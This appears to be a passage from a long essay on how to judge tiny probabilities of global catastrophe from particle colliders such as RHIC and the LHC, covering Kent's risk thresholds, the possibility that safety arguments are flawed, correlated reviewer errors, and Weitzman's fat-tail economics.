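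A more serious difficulty is that the waste rule limits the risk to each exposed person, whereas Kent uses it to limit total deaths. At the RHIC limit, each person on Earth would run a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, 500 times below the rule's limit of 1 in a million, so the collider would comply with the rule as written. That reading cannot be right for a worldwide hazard, because it would permit 6,000 expected deaths a year. Still, 10⁻¹⁵ is Kent's extension of British policy to a case it was not written for. The waste rule is also unusually strict. On Kent's figures, a site exactly at the limit would kill one person every 200,000 years on average. Someone who finds the rule too strict has little reason to accept 10⁻¹⁵, though they may still think that 120 deaths are too many.

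### Counting people not yet born

Both thresholds leave out future generations. Kent sees no good reason to value a stranger alive today above one born later, and he thinks our lives matter largely because they belong to a continuing human history. He assumes that ten billion people will be alive at any time, each living for a hundred years, and that humanity will last for the billion years the Earth has left. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, about ten million times the present population. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million gives his third threshold, 10⁻²² a year.

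| What the threshold assumes | Probability must be well below | How far the RHIC limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| One certain death is not negligible; only living people count | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole experiment | About 120 times |
| Total deaths no higher than the British waste rule implies; only living people count | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 2 million times |
| The same rule, with future lives counted equally | 10⁻²² a year | 20 trillion times |

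The last row depends on a guess about the next billion years. If humanity has only 10,000 years left, there are a hundred future lives for each present one, and the threshold is 10⁻¹⁷. If people settle other planets, a possibility Kent ignores, the threshold should be much lower than 10⁻²².

The acceptable probability also depends on whether failing to come into existence is a loss. Kent points out that the British waste rules give people in the future at least as much protection as people today. But those rules protect people who will exist and might drink contaminated water. If the Earth is destroyed, later generations never exist, and it is hard to say who has lost anything. Kent concedes the difficulty and suggests testing one's view by asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed habitable. The number of immediate deaths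 is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must put a high value on the generations that could follow, while anyone who answers no can stop at the second row. Kent thought that too few people had discussed the question for anyone to know what the majority believed.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

Jaffe and colleagues, who wrote Brookhaven's safety report, had at first been much easier to satisfy. In the original version, from autumn 1999, they wrote that two of the less favourable cases in their lunar calculation still left "a comfortable margin of error", but they did not convert the margin into a probability. When Kent did so, one of the two cases gave an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth, or 600,000 expected deaths at that limit.

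It is hard to believe that four eminent physicists thought this comfortable, and in a note added in 2015 Kent suggested how the mistake might have happened. They had supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet, and found that the Moon would then have collected about 10,000. The Moon could not plausibly have survived that many, so its survival rules out near-certain disaster at RHIC by a huge margin. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC was 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have received one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 37 percent chance of receiving none. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

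After Kent criticised the wording, the four physicists revised their report. The version of May 2000 omits the phrase about a comfortable margin. It also lowers the limits tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, partly by allowing for strangelets that would break up at RHIC as well as on the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues now declined to say what limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity, and stressed that their case rested on theory.

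Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but was troubled by how the changes were handled publicly. As he understood it, the government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the press about the changes, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the original report. He may have missed a private exchange with officials. Johnson, writing in 2016, found that Brookhaven had extended and upgraded the collider without any new safety assessment.

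The published limits assumed ten years of operation and 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) reports that RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, after 25 runs with ten kinds of nuclei. In the final run, one detector recorded 40 billion gold collisions, twice the number that Dar and colleagues assumed for a whole year. The limit rises in proportion to the number of collisions, and so do expected deaths.

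When Johnson and a colleague asked about the upgrades in 2014, physicists at the laboratory answered that the collisions so far had caused no trouble. Johnson objected that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed. The lack of trouble is also weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, because a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster nearly always turns out well.

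### What the physics is worth

Kent's thresholds ignore a collider's possible benefits, without which no risk would be worth taking. Kent accepts this objection in part. A discovery at RHIC might one day save a great many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, although unforeseen harms are possible too. He does not think the objection affects the first test, because people who refuse to allow 120 deaths already know that they would be giving up the physics. A favourable cost-benefit analysis would also show only that the risk was justified, not that it was negligible, and nobody had defended RHIC on those grounds.

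Practical Ethics' *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a 2008 blog post about the LHC, does make a case of this kind, using an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose an experiment has a probability *P* of killing everyone and otherwise makes every life better by a factor *X*. The experiment does more good than harm on average if (1 − *P*) × *X* is greater than 1. For a risk of one in a billion, *X* only needs to be about 1.000000001. Counting future people makes no difference as long as they share the benefit, because the number of people appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

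At the RHIC limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the required improvement is worth about 50 seconds of an eighty-year life to each person, or 120 lifetimes across six billion people. This is Kent's calculation again, with a benefit weighed against the deaths. Fifty seconds per person seems a modest requirement for fundamental physics to meet.

But readers of the post pointed out that the choice was between running the collider now and running it after more study. A discovery made ten years later is worth nearly as much, and its value to distant generations may be the same. The only benefit of running the collider now is therefore having the discovery sooner, which may well be too small to justify the risk that more study would have removed. Another reader noted that the same formula would approve a 50 percent chance of ending everything if success would more than double the value of the world. Most people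 would refuse that bet because they are risk averse, which suggests that averages alone are a poor guide when everything is at stake.

Richard Posner, an American judge and economist, weighed the costs and benefits and reached the opposite conclusion. Johnson reports that Posner thought RHIC mainly satisfied scientific curiosity and was not worth even a slight risk of global catastrophe. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, Parson (2007) agreed that such risks deserve more attention but found the book's cost-benefit framework thin and unevenly applied. The result of such an analysis depends almost entirely on how much one values discoveries not yet made.

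### Would such limits stop everything?

Any action has some remote chance of ending the world. In the discussion under the Practical Ethics post, its author remarked that quantum tunnelling could always produce a planet-eating dragon. He thought that banning anything that raised the chance of catastrophe above its normal level would rule out everything new or large.

Kent replies that his limits would apply to specific proposed mechanisms, and that a policy that proved impossible to apply consistently would have to change. He thinks more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have reduced the limits for RHIC considerably. He accepts that some interesting experiments would be delayed and others might never take place.

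The limits on vacuum decay meet even his strictest threshold. Jaffe and colleagues report that cosmic-ray evidence limits the chance of vacuum decay over RHIC's whole programme to 2 × 10⁻³⁶, and even their weaker limit for gold nuclei is well below 10⁻²² a year. The astronomical limits on strangelets come near the threshold only on favourable assumptions, so showing that a collider meets it would depend on theory.

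Another objection is that survival is not the only thing that matters. People climb mountains and smoke despite the danger, and perhaps humanity should likewise take small risks. Kent grants that this is arguable but sees no agreement on any other value that could guide policy. The comparison also leaves out consent, since climbers choose the danger for themselves.

### The asteroid test

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered comparing the risks from colliders with natural dangers. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years and might well wipe out humanity. Kent puts the resulting risk of extinction between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year, allowing for the chance that some people would survive. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a more cautious version, very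 much smaller.

RHIC would not clearly have passed. The upper bound on its risk, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is twice the threshold, although the true risk may be far lower. RHIC looks better in a comparison of expected deaths. Parson gives a total of 1,000 to 10,000 a year for asteroids of all sizes, whereas the upper bound for RHIC amounts to 12 a year.

Kent thinks the comparison is irrelevant. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years whatever happens, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that it barely raised the total number of deaths. Nor are asteroids a fixed background risk, since people may be able to deflect them. Kent acknowledges that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable, and it can help a government that wants to save lives see that asteroids may be the larger problem. That is a reason to spend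 money on asteroids, but it does not justify adding another avoidable risk.

### Multiplying a limit by the world's population

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the limit of 1 in 50 million, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the figure by the number of people on Earth. Kent treats the remark as a warning about the expertise of scientists whom institutions choose to defend their experiments. A similar but better objection is that the figure is only an upper bound on the risk, so the true expected number of deaths may be zero.

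A columnist in The Harvard Crimson took a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster over ten years, calculated that RHIC would kill 60 people a year on average, and described losing sleep over the 600 victims. The physicist Gary Feldman told the newspaper that the risk was too close to zero for such analysis to be helpful. He may have been right, but he could only have known it from theory, because the limit of 1 in 50 million does not show that the risk is close to zero.

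Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects such numbers. He distinguishes established probabilities, such as for coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive" ones derived from untested assumptions, and he thinks it foolish to act on the fictive ones. He says someone could invent a theory that poetry drives people to mass murder, and that this would be no reason to ban poets. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a speculative disaster as likely. But it also applies to the physicists who published these limits as reassurance, because a figure too fictive to justify stopping a collider is also too fictive to show that the collider is safe.

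Kent criticizes that reassurance without giving any reason to think a disaster is likely. He says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. Theory and astronomical evidence might be convincing together even if neither is enough alone, but he warns against treating them as independent safeguards. The astronomical limits rest partly on theory, so the same mistake could undermine both.

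## Why a safety estimate is only as good as its argument

A limit such as 1 in 50 million depends on a long argument and is reliable only if that argument is sound. Physicists sometimes make mistakes, and the chance that they have made one may be far larger than the probability they report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how the chance of a mistake affects the risk.

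### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the safety argument being sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether the argument is sound or not. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

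"Not A" is *argument failure*, meaning that the safety argument is unsound because of an error in theory, model or calculation. Argument failure removes the reason for confidence that the experiment is safe, but the experiment may still be safe, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. Even if it is unsound, we think a catastrophe is unlikely, and put the chance in that case at 1 in 1,000. Argument failure then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, while the report's own figure adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was unsound.

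Reporting a smaller figure hardly changes the total. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main paper on black holes at the LHC, said in a talk at Oxford that if such black holes were dangerous, the chance of one particular white dwarf having survived would be below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if we used this as the chance of disaster in the example, instead of one in a billion, the total would still be one in a million. Calling the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did with atmospheric ignition, doesn't help either, because it only sets P(X|A) to zero. That may well be the right value of P(X|A), but P(X) is still above zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, CERN's chief science officer explained in 2007 that officials had instructions to say that the probability of a disaster was zero, not that it was very small.

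For most risks, it isn't worth adjusting an estimate for the possibility that the argument behind it is flawed. If the estimated chance of failure is 10 percent, the adjustment might change it to 10.001 percent. An extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the possible outcome is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into three parts. A *theory* is general, like Newton's mechanics. A *model* applies it to the case in hand, for instance by giving the positions, speeds and masses of the Earth and an asteroid and leaving out whatever seems not to matter. A *calculation* then works out what the model implies. Theories and models only need to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons in atoms. If T, M and C stand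 for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

on the assumption that slips in calculation are equally likely whatever the quality of the theory and model. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has a chance of about 3 in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues give the age of the Earth as an example of a failed theory. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the rise of temperature with depth underground to calculate how long the planet had been cooling from a molten state. He got between 24 and 400 million years and later settled on about 20 million. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. They repeat the usual explanation for his error, which is that nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

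Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because he treated it as rigid, as Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed in American Scientist (2007). Over millions of years the rock of the mantle flows and carries heat upward, which keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for far longer than conduction could. Including radioactive heat would have barely changed Kelvin's answer, because in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, which contain about 5 percent of the mantle's volume. His age for the Earth was therefore a failure of the model. He also calculated that the Sun could have shone for at most 100 million years, which was a failure of theory because nobody had discovered nuclear fusion.

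The example of a failed model has a similar problem. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. In *Castle Bravo*, a history for the American defence department, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation, and call Bravo the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. A crew member from a Japanese fishing boat died.

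For decades people blamed Castle Bravo's unexpectedly high yield on lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. The designers had supposedly left its reactions out of their model, and those reactions supplied much of the energy. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Calculations with modern Los Alamos codes show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness, perhaps in how the designers modelled the behaviour of materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Castle Bravo is still a clear example of argument failure in a hard science, by people who knew that lives were at stake, even though nobody can say with confidence seventy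 years later which part of the argument failed.

Failures of calculation are easier to identify. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software used Imperial units while NASA's expected metric ones. Other mistakes appear only under extreme conditions. A standard search routine in the Java programming language contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because the routine failed only when searching very large lists. Such errors are worrying in an unprecedented experiment, which by definition relies on calculations outside the range where anyone has checked them against experience.

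### How often arguments fail

To use the formula, we need at least a rough estimate of P(not A), but there are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrowed figures from elsewhere.

| Evidence | Error rate | Main weakness as a guide to physics |
|---|---|---|
| Retractions of biomedical papers | About 6 in 100,000; an estimated 0.1 to 1 percent if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do | Some retractions are for misconduct, and many serious errors never lead to one |
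| Wrong doses of drugs in hospitals | About 1 to 2 percent of administrations | Busy staff with little time to check |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11 percent | Mostly rounding and copying errors |

"Probing the Improbable" infers that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable", and that a serious flaw in a whole paper is more likely than that.

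These figures don't apply well to safety reports. A physicist writing one has months to check the work, and colleagues and critics review it afterwards. Most of the journal errors also would not have changed the paper's conclusion, whereas argument failure requires an error large enough to overturn it. People also misquote the figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* applies the last figure to the LHC but misreports 11 percent of statistical *results* as one in ten *articles*, which is a different quantity.

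Some evidence has since come from physics itself. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) translates part of a 2006 paper on particle theory into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The 2006 paper's main theorem turned out to be false. The paper had been a standard reference for twenty years, and Tooby-Smith picked it partly because an error seemed unlikely. It was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to check this way. But the theorem fails only in borderline cases, and Tooby-Smith does not expect much effect on later work.

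*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems that specialists had already solved. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases the agent had been right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 50 expert-written questions in condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 and discarded one, though this count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. People write test questions less carefully than safety reports, so neither result gives an error rate we could apply to a collider's safety report. But they show that experts in a mathematical science quite often make undetected errors in their own specialities.

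Ord and colleagues also point out that RHIC's safety case neglected the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this error when the collider had been running for five years. It was not fatal to the safety case, but their attempt to repair it introduced another error, which Kent found.

We can't tell from this whether the chance of a flawed argument in a careful safety report is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but we can rule out anything near one in a billion. By Ord and colleagues' count, the argument that limits the strangelet risk at RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year has around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. If any such error invalidated the argument, the possibility of error would add more to the risk than the published limit if P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given that the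 argument fails, exceeded about one in 1.5 million.

### The formula applied to the LHC

There were about 6.5 billion people in 2008. If *l* is the largest number of expected deaths we would accept from running the LHC, then 6.5 billion × P(X) must be no more than *l*. P(X) is at least as large as the part that comes from argument failure, so

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

Ord and colleagues tried a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which caps the acceptable probability of catastrophe at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 safety cases as good as the LHC's would contain a serious error. P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety case is seriously flawed, then has to be below 0.15 percent, so even in that case we must be more than 99.85 percent sure that the collider is harmless. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this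 without a substantive argument and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

A limit of 1,000 deaths is also generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept at most ten, and that limit lowers the ceiling to 0.0015 percent.

The most serious objection to this approach is that P(X|not A) is a guess. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics*, part of a series of blog posts, criticises people who give an implausible claim a non-trivial probability without new evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes to make it matter. The formula makes this easy to do. Setting P(X|not A) at 1 percent because it sounds modest gives the LHC 6,500 expected deaths, while setting it at one in a million gives fewer than one.

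Ord and colleagues did not choose a value. They said few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea", and left it to defenders of the collider to justify a low one. This seems too pessimistic. The LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions of a suitable kind. The safety case assumes for the sake of argument that such dimensions exist, so the doubts about them remain even if the safety case fails. Someone who gave these dimensions a 1 in 100 chance of existing, and a black hole made this way a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, would arrive at 0.1 percent. That passes the test if the limit is 1,000 deaths, but not if it is ten. These numbers are also guesses, but they concern particular physical questions, and a physicist could argue for better ones.

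*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* avoids guessing P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, by using the error rate itself, 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, as the upper limit on the risk. This amounts to setting P(X|not A) to 1. The limit is valid but almost useless, because at 1 in 100 it allows 65 million expected deaths for any experiment that people fear could kill everyone, even if the experiment is perfectly safe.

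The objection works against anyone who uses the formula to show that a collider is dangerous. But it does not justify the published figure, because anyone who relies on that figure is also guessing that P(X|not A) is practically zero. A safety report could address this by giving reasons for a low value, but collider reports have not usually attempted to do so.

### Does the argument prove too much?

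Another objection is that if the report may be wrong, the risk could be lower than it says as well as higher. Ord and colleagues answer that when the reported probability is one in a billion, the risk could be only slightly lower but much higher, so nearly any value of P(X|not A) will raise the total. This reply works for a report that estimates the probability, but less well for one that gives only an upper limit, as Dar and colleagues did for RHIC, because the true risk may be far below the limit even after we allow for a mistake. In that case, the possibility of a mistake makes us less sure that the risk is below the limit at all.

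A third worry is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any attempted proof might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel. They don't cancel for a collider, because physicists have described how running one might make a black hole or a strangelet, and nobody has described how leaving it off would. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* similarly points out that the joke about quantum mechanics letting the LHC produce dragons could also be used to defend tobacco, since a cigarette might turn into a stick of dynamite.

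The reply works for pencils, but it depends on telling a plausible mechanism from a fanciful one. It also leaves out unknown unknowns, for which nobody has described a mechanism. Here the pencil differs from the collider in another way, because people have dropped pencils countless times and nothing has happened.

Finally, the argument also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper, which may be mistaken. They accept this and show that it makes little difference. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should believe the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the figure should be one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Their paper does repeat the wrong explanations of Kelvin's error and of Castle Bravo, and it gets the name of the Mars spacecraft wrong, but none of these mistakes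 affects the formula, so their reply succeeds.

### What a second opinion buys

The chance of argument failure never reaches zero, but further arguments can reduce it. If two arguments each show that an experiment is safe, we lose our reason for confidence only when both fail. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*.

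Suppose each argument fails 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.01 percent of the time. But if the second also fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail 0.5 percent of the time, fifty times as often. The last column below assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when both fail.

| Share of the first argument's failures that the second shares | Chance that both fail | Chance of catastrophe |
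|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 0.01 percent | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 in 1 million |
| 50 percent | 0.5 percent | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 percent | 1 in 100,000 |

If two safety arguments share half their failures, the second only halves the risk of error. Adding more arguments of the same kind may then reduce it hardly at all. If the shared failures come from a mistake that everyone trained in the field makes, ten reviewers from that field will miss it, just as two would.

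This seems to have happened at the LHC, though with a magnet rather than the safety case. In 2007 a magnet unit burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the problem. If each review had independently had a 1 in 10 chance of missing it, the chance of all four doing so would have been 1 in 10,000. It is much more likely that the reviewers were looking at the design in the same way.

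AI agents can also share blind spots. In the trial by Chandra and colleagues, Astra with web access failed on one of the 50 problems, and the other four agents failed on the same one. On a different problem, two of the weaker agents used formulas from the same published paper without noticing that the formulas hold in five dimensions and the question was about four.

Agreement between different methods is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Kelvin calculated the ages of the Earth and the Sun separately, and the results roughly agreed, which probably made him more confident. Both estimates were far too low, for different reasons.

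The arithmetic gives a reason to look for reviewers with different methods and training, even if they have less expertise. If an insider misses a fatal flaw 1 percent of the time, an outsider misses it 20 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it 0.2 percent of the time. Two insiders who each miss it 1 percent of the time but share half their failures will both miss it 0.5 percent of the time. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which outsiders raise more easily. For example, Horace Dudley, an outsider, mistakenly revived the fear of atmospheric ignition in 1975.

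Different checks also catch different failures. Having other people repeat the work catches many slips, and Ord and colleagues considered it the most effective remedy. They also suggested having a team of critics challenge the team that makes the assessment. A proof checker like Lean can remove nearly all doubt about the mathematics it covers. AI agents have made independent calculation cheap, and Astra's answers cost less than three dollars each on average. These checks raise P(C), the chance that the calculation is correct. They do much less for P(T) and P(M|T), because even a perfect check of the calculation doesn't show that the model is right.

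Kelvin's arithmetic was correct, but John Perry, a professor of engineering and his former assistant, found the flaw in his argument. Perry wrote in 1895 that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and questioned the assumptions instead. He showed that if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the planet could be two or three billion years old. He had first tried to persuade Kelvin privately, but Kelvin dismissed him.

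## Unbounded losses, irreversibility and the value of waiting

Checking a safety argument, as Perry checked Kelvin's reasoning, can reduce the chance of disaster but never removes it, and nobody can closely estimate the remaining risk. Statisticians and economists have tried to work out how cautious to be in that situation.

### Small risks that add up

If each experiment independently has a probability *p* of ending everything, the chance of surviving *n* experiments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 700 experiments with a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, that chance is 0.496, so disaster is about as likely as not.

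In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for caution on this kind of accumulation. Each risk seems reasonable as a one-off, but anyone who accepts it on those grounds has to accept the next one too, and after enough repetitions ruin is practically certain. They take the term "ruin" from the mathematics of gambling, where a player who has lost everything cannot bet again.

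The arithmetic depends on the dangers being independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laws of physics make a certain collider deadly. Either the first run destroys the Earth or no run ever will, so 700 runs are no more dangerous than one. The even odds apply to 700 different experiments, each with a separate danger. The arithmetic also depends on the risk not shrinking too fast. If each experiment taught us enough to halve the risk of the next, an endless series starting at 1 in 1,000 would have a total risk below 2 in 1,000.

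The argument is therefore more useful for setting a general policy than for judging a single proposal. To keep the total risk from 700 independent experiments below 1 in 1,000, a society would have to limit each one's risk to about 1.4 in a million. A panel that reviewed proposals one at a time could easily approve 700 experiments whose combined risk nobody would have accepted.

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as an infinite harm, because it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin, however small, then carries infinite expected harm, so no benefit could justify it. But this would make a 1 in 10 chance of ruin no worse than a 1 in a billion chance. The loss is also not infinite, since even Kent's count of future lives came to 10¹⁷.

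Taleb and colleagues avoid some absurd results by limiting the rule to "genuine" risks of ruin, which must be able to spread through a whole system. This excludes a monster in Loch Ness, which could harm only people near the lake. It also excludes scratching one's nose, because the Earth has survived trillions of equally small disturbances. They add that we would not be here if such disturbances were ruinous, but an observation selection effect makes our survival weak evidence of safety.

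### How limited data make a fat tail

The ruin argument takes *p* as given, but a different argument concerns how we estimate the probability of extreme events. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Body weight has a thin tail, meaning that extremes become rarer at least exponentially fast, while wealth has a fat tail, meaning that they become rarer more slowly.

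It can be hard to tell from data whether a tail is fat or thin. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a curve of each kind to the same estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both curves give an even chance of at least 3°C of warming.

| Eventual warming of at least | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a fat tail |
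|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| 6°C | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4 percent |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8 percent |

Experience mostly informs us about the middle of the range, where the curves nearly agree. At 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

An earlier paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), argued that anyone who learns from limited data should end up with a fat-tailed probability distribution, even if the true distribution is thin-tailed. Let *Y* be the natural logarithm of the ratio of future consumption, after subtracting any damage, to today's consumption, so that *Y* = −2.3 means consumption falls 90 percent below today's level. Suppose *Y* follows a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed, with a known mean μ and an unknown spread *s* that we have to estimate from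 *n* past observations.

Very large spreads fit the observations badly, but we cannot rule them out. For large *s*, the probability of a spread *s* shrinks only in proportion to 1/*s*ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects the strength of our prior knowledge. Averaging the bell curves for all possible spreads, weighted by these probabilities, gives a curve that looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. With ten observations and a neutral starting belief, a fall of six times the estimated spread has a chance of about 1 in 15,000, compared with 1 in a billion if we knew the spread exactly.

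To value losses, economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. They often write the dollar's value as *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

For any particular spread *s*, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, before discounting for time, is e^(−ημ + η²*s*²/2). This is finite, but it grows exponentially with *s*², while the probability of a large *s* shrinks only as a power of *s*. The average over all spreads is therefore infinite, however many observations we have. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

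Taken literally, Weitzman's dismal theorem would require society to give up nearly all its income to reduce a catastrophic risk even slightly. Weitzman did not take it literally, and asked whether doing so would "freeze all progress". He removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to make its own destruction less likely. For individuals, studies put the value of a life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption per head. Weitzman thought the figure for a whole civilisation might be much higher. His formula implies that people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 200 chance of the end of life on Earth if the figure is 1,000, and 33 percent if it is 100. The result is finite, but it depends on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

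### Putting a limit on the loss

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if risk aversion is also high relative to how fast the tail thins out. Using output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated that the exponent for the tail of economic collapses was between about 2.3 and 4.5, where a higher exponent means a thinner tail. Taking 3 as typical, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

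This is less reassuring than it sounds. An exponent of 3 ordinarily means that the chance of consumption falling below a fraction *c* of its usual level shrinks in proportion to *c*³, so the expected value becomes infinite at a risk aversion of 3, not 4. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) reports published estimates of risk aversion from 1.5 to 4. The countries in the data could also trade with a surviving outside world, and no such record could include a collapse that killed everyone.

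Nordhaus argues more convincingly that even if the expected loss from a danger is infinite, the benefit of a particular policy against it may be small. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on deflecting smaller ones. Cancelling an experiment removes all of its danger, including the worst outcomes, but reviewing it removes only the danger that the reviewers find.

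Pindyck objected to the assumption that an extra dollar could ever be infinitely valuable. Zero consumption usually means death, and people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. In his simplified model, warming of *T* degrees leaves a fraction 1/(1 + *T*) of consumption. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at 10°C, when 91 percent of consumption is lost, its expected value is just under 13 times today's, whether the probability distribution for warming has a fat or thin tail. If the limit is instead set at 15°C, at three times the value reached there, the expected value is about 30 times today's with a fat tail and about 13 times with a thin one.

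Pindyck is right that any limit removes the infinity, but the choice of limit can then decide the result, as Weitzman argues. For an experiment that could kill everyone, the value of all the lives lost is at least an obvious limit. Weitzman's warning about data still applies, especially to an experiment that has never been run. If the safety case assumes a thin tail, that assumption has to come from theory because there are no observations to support it.

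### What waiting is worth

A third argument for caution applies even when the possible losses are finite and the decision-maker is not averse to risk. It began in 1974 with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by the economist Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it will be worth to later generations.

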